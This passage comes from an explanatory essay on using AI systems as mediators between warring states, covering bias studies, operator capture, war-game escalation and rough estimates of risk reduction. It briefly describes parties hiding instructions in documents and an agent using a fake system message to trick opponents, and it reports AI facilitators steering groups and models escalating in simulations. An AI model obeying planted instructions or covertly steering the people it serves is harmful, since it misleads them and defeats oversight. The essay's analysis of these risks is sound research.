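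Small changes in wording can also have large effects. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, each playing a national leader, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" reduced it to 7.3. Changing a model's role from leader to mediator might well change its answers even more, but a mediator that seems peaceful during a test may still be less so afterwards.

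Two studies come closer to mediation. *ProMediate* (2025) tested models as mediators in simulated negotiations with several parties and found no consistent gain in consensus. It warns that an AI system's replies could inflame a conversation that has already turned abusive. *The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026) simulated the same maritime crisis in English and Turkish. Llama 4 used more coercive language in Turkish, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used much less. Each model played only one role, so this difference may come from the roles rather than the models. Still, a mediator often addresses each delegation in its own language, and one that was sterner in Turkish than in Greek would be unfair to the Turkish delegation even if it made both sides the same proposals.

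Simple safeguards reduced escalation in a small test. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a war game in which one small model played eight countries. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. Both results come from ten runs with a single model, again playing leaders, and tension still rose over the two simulated weeks. The instruction would be easy to add to an AI mediator, but developers should first check that it doesn't make the mediator press the weaker side to give in for the sake of calm.

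### Capture, hacking and suspicion

Whoever runs an AI mediator can change its instructions without the parties noticing. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) audited a feature of the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain users' posts. On posts about abortion, the explanations leaned pro-life, and the researchers traced this to one part of X's instructions to the model. The audit doesn't show that X intended the lean, but an operator who wanted to bias a mediator could do it in the same way.

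Satisfaction surveys are a poor way to detect a captured mediator, because participants might be pleased with the result. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real money among charities. An AI facilitator did not significantly improve consensus, and it measurably steered the groups, but people consistently preferred discussions with one.

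A hacker could also read both sides' private limits or alter a proposal. A party could hide instructions in its own documents, much as one agent in the MIT negotiation competition tricked its opponents with a fake system message. Propaganda may also influence a mediator, though more slowly. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models agreed with pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian framings in different languages. Its findings suggest that information warfare may shape the text developers use to train models, in which case a government could influence a mediator years before the talks began.

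Even an honest AI mediator may be suspected of national bias, since most leading models come from companies in the United States or China. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) gives some grounds for this suspicion. Bladon and Bent asked seven small open models which country had acted more justifiably in a series of invented disputes, before and after their developers trained them to act as assistants. In six of the seven, this training shifted the answers in the direction one would expect from the developer's country or region. The largest shift was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from near neutrality to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1. But six out of seven could be chance, and none of the other three Chinese models ended up clearly favouring China.

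In a test of 24 models, however, *PowerBench* (2026) found that American and Chinese models leaned in the same direction when asked to shift power between parties from opposite sides of the US–China divide. The developer's nationality is therefore an unreliable guide to a model's bias. This may not reassure a government deciding whether to trust a mediator, because the government will also worry about who can read the records.

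A known bias need not disqualify a mediator. In Kydd's model, a moderate bias made a mediator's warnings easier to believe. A hidden bias is worse because neither side can allow for it. Swapping the countries' names and comparing the model's answers is a tested way to detect bias, but it doesn't remove it. The other safeguards are mostly proposals. The two sides could choose the model and its instructions together, then run a fixed copy on machines that both can inspect. This would require a stronger version of the sealed auditor described earlier. Joint human review has worked in practice, as in the Israeli–Palestinian project, but no one has compared mediation with and without it.

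### One model in many negotiations

If most AI mediators ran on the same model, they would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human mediators make different ones because they have different backgrounds.

If many ceasefire talks use the same AI model, one flaw could make them all fail together. Suppose ten talks each use a mediator with a 10 per cent chance of having a serious blind spot, such as misreading a common type of disarmament clause. On average, one of the ten talks goes wrong, whether or not the mediators use the same model. With ten unrelated models, the chance that five or more talks go wrong is about 0.2 per cent. With a single shared model, the chance that all ten go wrong is 10 per cent. Outside powers can send envoys and troops to rescue one failed ceasefire much more easily than ten.

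IFIT sensibly advises people to consult several models, but models from different companies may still make the same errors. The configurations that failed Kryshtal's balance test came from at least three companies, and *PowerBench* found the same lean in American and Chinese models. Nobody seems to have tested whether a panel of models mediates better than one. A useful first step would be to give several models the same past negotiations and count how often they make the same mistake.

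### Agreements that harm other people

Mediation could help two parties reach an agreement that harms others. On 23 August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with a secret protocol that divided much of eastern Europe between them. Nine days later, Germany invaded Poland. A mediator who had helped draft the pact could have reported that both parties fully endorsed it.

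Forethought warns that tools for helping enemies agree could also help companies fix prices or small groups seize power. They could help allies prepare a joint attack too. These groups have much the same problem as two governments negotiating disarmament, because they need acceptable terms and each member fears that the others will cheat. A confidential auditor could assure every member of a cartel that the rest were keeping to their quotas. Coup plotters also risk approaching someone who reports them, and a trusted go-between that kept each person's answer secret would reduce that risk.

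The intended victims could use the same tools. Citizens could organise against a coup, and small states could form a defensive alliance strong enough to deter an attack. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Much may depend on secrecy, which conspiracies need but legitimate agreements usually don't. An operator could therefore require the final terms to be published while keeping each side's private limits confidential. That rule would have exposed the 1939 protocol. The rule is untested, and conspirators could avoid it by running an open model themselves.

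Developers can also train models to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals may be uneven. *PowerBench* found that models resisted requests in which China would take power from its allies or from neutral countries, although it detected no net bias for or against China. If a mediator's refusals depended on which country was asking, it would strengthen some alliances and hinder others.

### Talks as cover for rearming

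In 1998 Colombia's president, Andrés Pastrana, withdrew government troops from an area about the size of Switzerland to begin talks with the FARC rebels. The rebels used the area to train fighters and hold hostages. Meanwhile, the government rebuilt its army with American aid. The war continued after the talks collapsed in 2002.

A party can gain from talks it never intends to complete. Suppose side A's chance of winning a war against side B would rise from 40% to 50% during six months of negotiation, and war would inflict losses on each side worth 10% of what is in dispute. The smallest share A would accept then rises from 30% to 40%, and the largest share B can hope to keep without a fight falls from 70% to 60%. B may do best to refuse to talk, which would also rule out a settlement reached in good faith.

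An AI mediator could make stalling easier, because it can always produce another draft. But if it can redraft an agreement in minutes, a delegation could no longer plausibly blame the drafting for months of delay.

Human mediators already try to prevent this abuse by setting deadlines and making talks conditional on a ceasefire that observers can check. AI-assisted satellite monitoring could help those observers, but no one has yet tested whether it prevents bad-faith negotiation. Deadlines can also be dangerous, because a side that expects to lose when time runs out has a reason to gamble. All three all-out nuclear wars in Payne's games began when a model faced defeat or an existential threat as a deadline approached, though real leaders may be more cautious. A short pause in fighting can still be worth the risk if it saves lives and neither side can rearm much faster than the other.

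### Peace on unjust terms

In the bargaining model of war, the terms of a settlement depend on military strength, regardless of who is in the right. The Dayton agreement of 1995 ended a war in Bosnia that had killed about 100,000 people. It also left Srebrenica in the Serb-run half of the country a few months after the genocide there, which many survivors saw as a reward for the killing.

An AI system that looks for the text most acceptable to both sides will tend to produce settlements of this kind, because the stronger side can hold out for more. The system may also make the injustice harder to see. Kryshtal's list of harmful patterns includes treating the parties as equals when one has far more power and using neutral language that hides what the weaker side suffers. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper reports that the Habermas Machine's revised statements give extra weight to minorities,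 but this would not correct the problem, because the weaker side in a war may be the majority.

A mediator can also please everyone with vague wording. In 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel took this to mean some of the territories and Arab states took it to mean all of them, and they have disagreed about it ever since. Diplomats sometimes leave a clause vague on purpose so that talks can continue. The danger is that an AI mediator might do this without anyone having decided to. It could instead list the possible readings of each clause and ask each side privately which one it means. That would be easy to try, but there seem to be no trials of it.

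The best defence of an unjust settlement is that the people who would die in a longer war may prefer it, and an outsider who rejects it on their behalf takes on a heavy responsibility. Most mediators accept this up to a point, but the UN's mediation guidance bars its mediators from endorsing agreements that grant amnesty for genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. An operator could give an AI mediator the same rule. Kryshtal's results are a good reason to test whether the AI would still follow the rule if both delegations had crimes to hide and asked it for more neutral wording.

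## How much could AI mediation lower the risk of catastrophe?

Nobody can measure this directly, because there is no public record of an AI system mediating between enemies at war. A rough estimate depends on how likely a catastrophic war is, how many such wars better bargaining could prevent, whether leaders would use an AI mediator, and how often it would work. Forecasters have worked mainly on the likelihood of war.

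### Forecasts of war between great powers

Metaculus is a forecasting website that combines volunteers' predictions. In mid-November 2025, it gave a 15 per cent probability of yes for TomL's *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021). A month earlier, it gave 10 per cent for Stevens's *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021). The table adds three related questions.

| Event | Forecast | Forecasters |
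|---|---|---|
| US–China war before 2035 | 15% | 575 |
| US–China war before 2050 | 15% | 60 |
| Nuclear conflict between any of the US, China and Taiwan before 2035 | 1.5% | 28 |
| US–Russia war before 2050 | 10% | 406 |
| War between Russia and NATO countries other than the US by 2035 | 12.5% | 121 |

Taken literally, forecasts of 15 per cent by both 2035 and 2050 would mean that the risk of a US–China war ends in 2035. A more likely explanation is that the 60 people who considered the longer period were a different group.

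Spread evenly over about nine years, 15 per cent is a risk of roughly 1.8 per cent a year. Great powers have fought about two wars a century over the last few centuries, or 2 per cent a year. The forecasters therefore gave one pair of countries almost as much risk as history suggests for all the great powers together. The peace since 1945 is only weak evidence that the risk has fallen. At a constant 2 per cent a year, the chance of 80 years without a great-power war would be:

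0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20, or 20 per cent

Even that peace depends on the definition, since American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea.

A war between great powers could also fail to become a catastrophe. The forecast for nuclear conflict is a tenth of that for a US–China war, which suggests that most forecasters expected such a war to stay conventional. A conventional war might still be catastrophic if it ended cooperation on AI.

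Expert surveys produce more alarming numbers, but these are easy to misread. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. More than 40 per cent expected a world war within ten years. This is the share of respondents who expected a war, and the average probability they would assign to one could be lower. If 40 per cent of them put the chance at 55 per cent and the rest put it at 5 per cent, their average forecast would be 25 per cent. *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of respondents to a UN survey expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within seven years. The UN cautions that its rankings measure perceptions. People may also have different events in mind, since neither international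 law nor conflict research has an agreed definition of a world war (Muggah, *Has World War III Already Begun?*, 2026).

The Metaculus figures are a better starting point, but they are a year old and predate the US naval blockade of Iran. In *5 Places World War III Could Break Out in 2027*, Farley (2026) sees no obvious reason to expect a Chinese attack in 2027 but warns that the Iran conflict keeps drawing American forces and missiles away from Asia.

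### Could smaller wars be nearly as dangerous?

Mediators mostly work on smaller wars, so how much they can lower catastrophic risk depends partly on how much those wars contribute to it. Experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, another US think tank, judged an escalation of Sudan's civil war the most likely of the crises they considered for 2026, but rated its impact on US interests as low.

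In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether great-power war is really a much more important source of catastrophic risk than civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts not fought between great powers, or whether the two are within a factor of ten. They consider three ways smaller wars could lead to catastrophe: starting a great-power war, making terrorism deadlier, and making it harder to keep AI systems under control.

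For direct escalation to a great-power war, they use this model:

risk = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that someone de-escalates)

The Cold War seems to count against this pathway, because dozens of proxy wars never led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and her co-authors answer that the pressure was high and crisis management was good, though sometimes only barely good enough. From 1977 to 1984, for example, US early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. They doubt that what helped then, such as having hours to decide and patrons who could restrain their proxies, will work as well when AI speeds up decisions and spreads convincing disinformation.

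A record without war proves little about how well leaders defuse dangerous confrontations. If they could defuse 99 per cent of them, they would have about a 60 per cent chance of getting through 50 without a war. At 98 per cent, the risk in each confrontation would be twice as high, but the chance of getting through all 50 would still be 36 per cent. A mediator who slightly improved the rate of de-escalation could therefore reduce the danger a lot, but nobody could see the improvement in the record for decades.

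Smaller wars can also raise tension between great powers indirectly. In the Sahel, three military governments expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries. In Ukraine, both sides have developed AI-assisted weapons in combat, and one Ukrainian system flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Rivals feel pressure to match these advances. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that such wars speed up the development of military AI, but much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely, since cheap drones may favour defenders.

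On terrorism, they argue that war zones teach skills that are hard to learn from a chatbot, such as using drones under fire. Their most speculative pathway is loss of control over AI. A government at war might deploy an AI system hastily, or use one to replace officials it has lost, when few people could notice or correct a fault.

The paper concludes that the evidence poorly supports the view that smaller wars matter much less, at least for great-power war and terrorism. This goes further than its evidence allows, because it doesn't estimate the risk from great-power conflict and its probabilities describe the direction of each effect, not its size. It may also count the spread of AI weapons twice, as it acknowledges. The paper gives good reasons to investigate smaller wars, but it can't show whether the gap is less than tenfold. The historian Odd Arne Westad also treats small wars as important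 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914* (2026), where his main lesson from 1914 is to end small conflicts before they grow.

### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Let C be the chance of a catastrophic war over the next few decades, and B the share of such wars that better bargaining could prevent. Let U be the chance that both sides use an AI mediator in those cases, and S the chance that the mediator then prevents the war.

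reduction in risk = C × B × U × S

| | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophic war (C) | 10% | 10% |
| Share that better bargaining could prevent (B) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance that both sides use the tool (U) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that it then succeeds (S) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reduction in risk | 0.06 percentage points | 1.25 percentage points |

On the cautious numbers, AI mediation would lower the risk from 10 to 9.94 per cent, and on the optimistic ones, to 8.75 per cent. If a catastrophic war killed 70 million people, roughly as many as the Second World War, the cautious reduction would save 42,000 lives on average and the optimistic one 875,000. So even a small reduction could be worth a good deal of effort.

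S is the least certain of the four numbers, because it could be positive or negative. In Hale and Gratch's refund experiment, walkouts were about 13 per cent less common with an AI mediator than with none, which is close to the cautious value of S. But the experiment included so few disputes that the standard margin of error runs from a walkout rate about 25 percentage points lower with the mediator to one 11 points higher.

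There is somewhat more evidence about the other numbers. Leaders often accept help from human mediators, but they may be less willing to accept it from software, particularly if a rival's companies built it. There is no good estimate of B because nobody has a reliable count of wars by cause. B is probably lower for wars that begin because one side fears the other's growing power, unless a mediator can also arrange inspections and penalties.

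Multiplying the average rates of use and success can also mislead, because the leaders most willing to use a mediator may need it least. Suppose half of the preventable wars are easy cases, in which both sides use the tool 18 per cent of the time but it succeeds in only 5 per cent of those uses, because most of the disputes that end peacefully would have been settled anyway. In the other half, the hard cases, both sides use it 2 per cent of the time and it succeeds in 35 per cent of those uses. The averages are still 10 per cent for use and 20 per cent for success, but the reduction in risk falls from 0.06 to 0.024 percentage points.

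The formula also leaves out any harm the technology might do. On the cautious estimate, AI mediation would prevent a catastrophic war in about one of every 1,700 possible futures. If the same technology also caused one that often, perhaps by helping allies plan a surprise attack, the benefit would disappear.

### Does this count as AI safety research?

According to the systemic safety argument, AI mediation can lower the risk of catastrophe because war makes AI more dangerous. It is harder to judge whether mediation deserves money and researchers that could go to other AI safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest judging research by its importance (how much risk it would remove if it went well), its neglectedness (how little others have explored it) and its tractability (how much progress extra resources would bring).

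In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), Hendrycks rates three areas of systemic safety on a scale of one to three dots.

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI | ••• | ••• | • |
| AI to improve leaders' forecasts and decisions | •• | ••• | •• |
| AI for cyberdefence | •• | ••• | ••• |

The top marks for Cooperative AI don't automatically apply to AI mediation, because the term mainly covers the behaviour of AI agents rather than mediation between people. The low mark for tractability doesn't carry over either, because it reflects how hard it was in 2022 to do research on several AI agents making long sequences of decisions. Anyone can now ask a language model to mediate a dispute, and the hard part is getting realistic evidence that it works.

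Supporters point to the large stakes and how little work is being done. 80,000 Hours finds only a handful of projects building AI tools for better collective decisions, while billions of dollars go into making AI agents more capable. It lists the area as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities.

One objection is that diplomacy is the bottleneck. If leaders won't talk, or nobody will guarantee a deal, a better mediator changes little. In the formula, doubling U reduces the risk exactly as much as doubling S, so money should go to whichever is cheaper to improve. For wars between great powers, it may well be cheaper to improve trust, access and political will, which software can't supply. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* says reducing the risk of such wars "seems very difficult", but also that the world badly needs experts who understand both geopolitics and the risks of advanced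 AI. Training such people might reduce the risk more than building another drafting tool.

Critics also expect companies to build negotiation tools anyway. 80,000 Hours accepts that this weakens the case, but notes that useful products can arrive long after the technology is ready. The science behind mRNA vaccines was ready in the mid-2000s, but the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 arrived in late 2020. Companies also have more reason to sell an adviser to one side than to build a mediator for two hostile governments. Philanthropists could therefore focus on the security, testing and neutral operation that such a mediator would need.

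An objection more specific to AI safety is that work on AI mediation could also make AI systems more capable in general, which could bring other dangers closer. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects of safety work "capabilities externalities." A good mediator has to predict what people will accept and plan several moves ahead, and those skills would also help an AI system manipulate people. 80,000 Hours replies that the effect would be tiny compared with that of existing investment in AI, and advises builders to avoid tools that depend on persuasion or strategic planning. That advice rules out part of what a mediator does. Testing existing models, protecting confidential records and training diplomats carry much less of this risk than training a new model to excel at negotiation.

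One criticism Hendrycks lists is that if nuclear weapons pose little existential risk (the risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential), a third world war probably doesn't pose much either. Someone who accepts this and cares only about human extinction might prefer research on AI systems themselves. The criticism is weaker for anyone who also cares about the tens of millions of people such a war could kill.

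### Who pays for the work

Several organisations fund work in this area, but little of the money is specifically for mediation between enemies. The Future of Life Foundation has run a fellowship, now closed to applications, whose project ideas 80,000 Hours recommends to people entering the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that began with a $15 million philanthropic commitment, makes grants mainly for research on how AI agents behave towards one another and towards people. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UN run their own projects. The companies can pay for large experiments, but a government may hesitate to trust a mediator that only its developer has tested.
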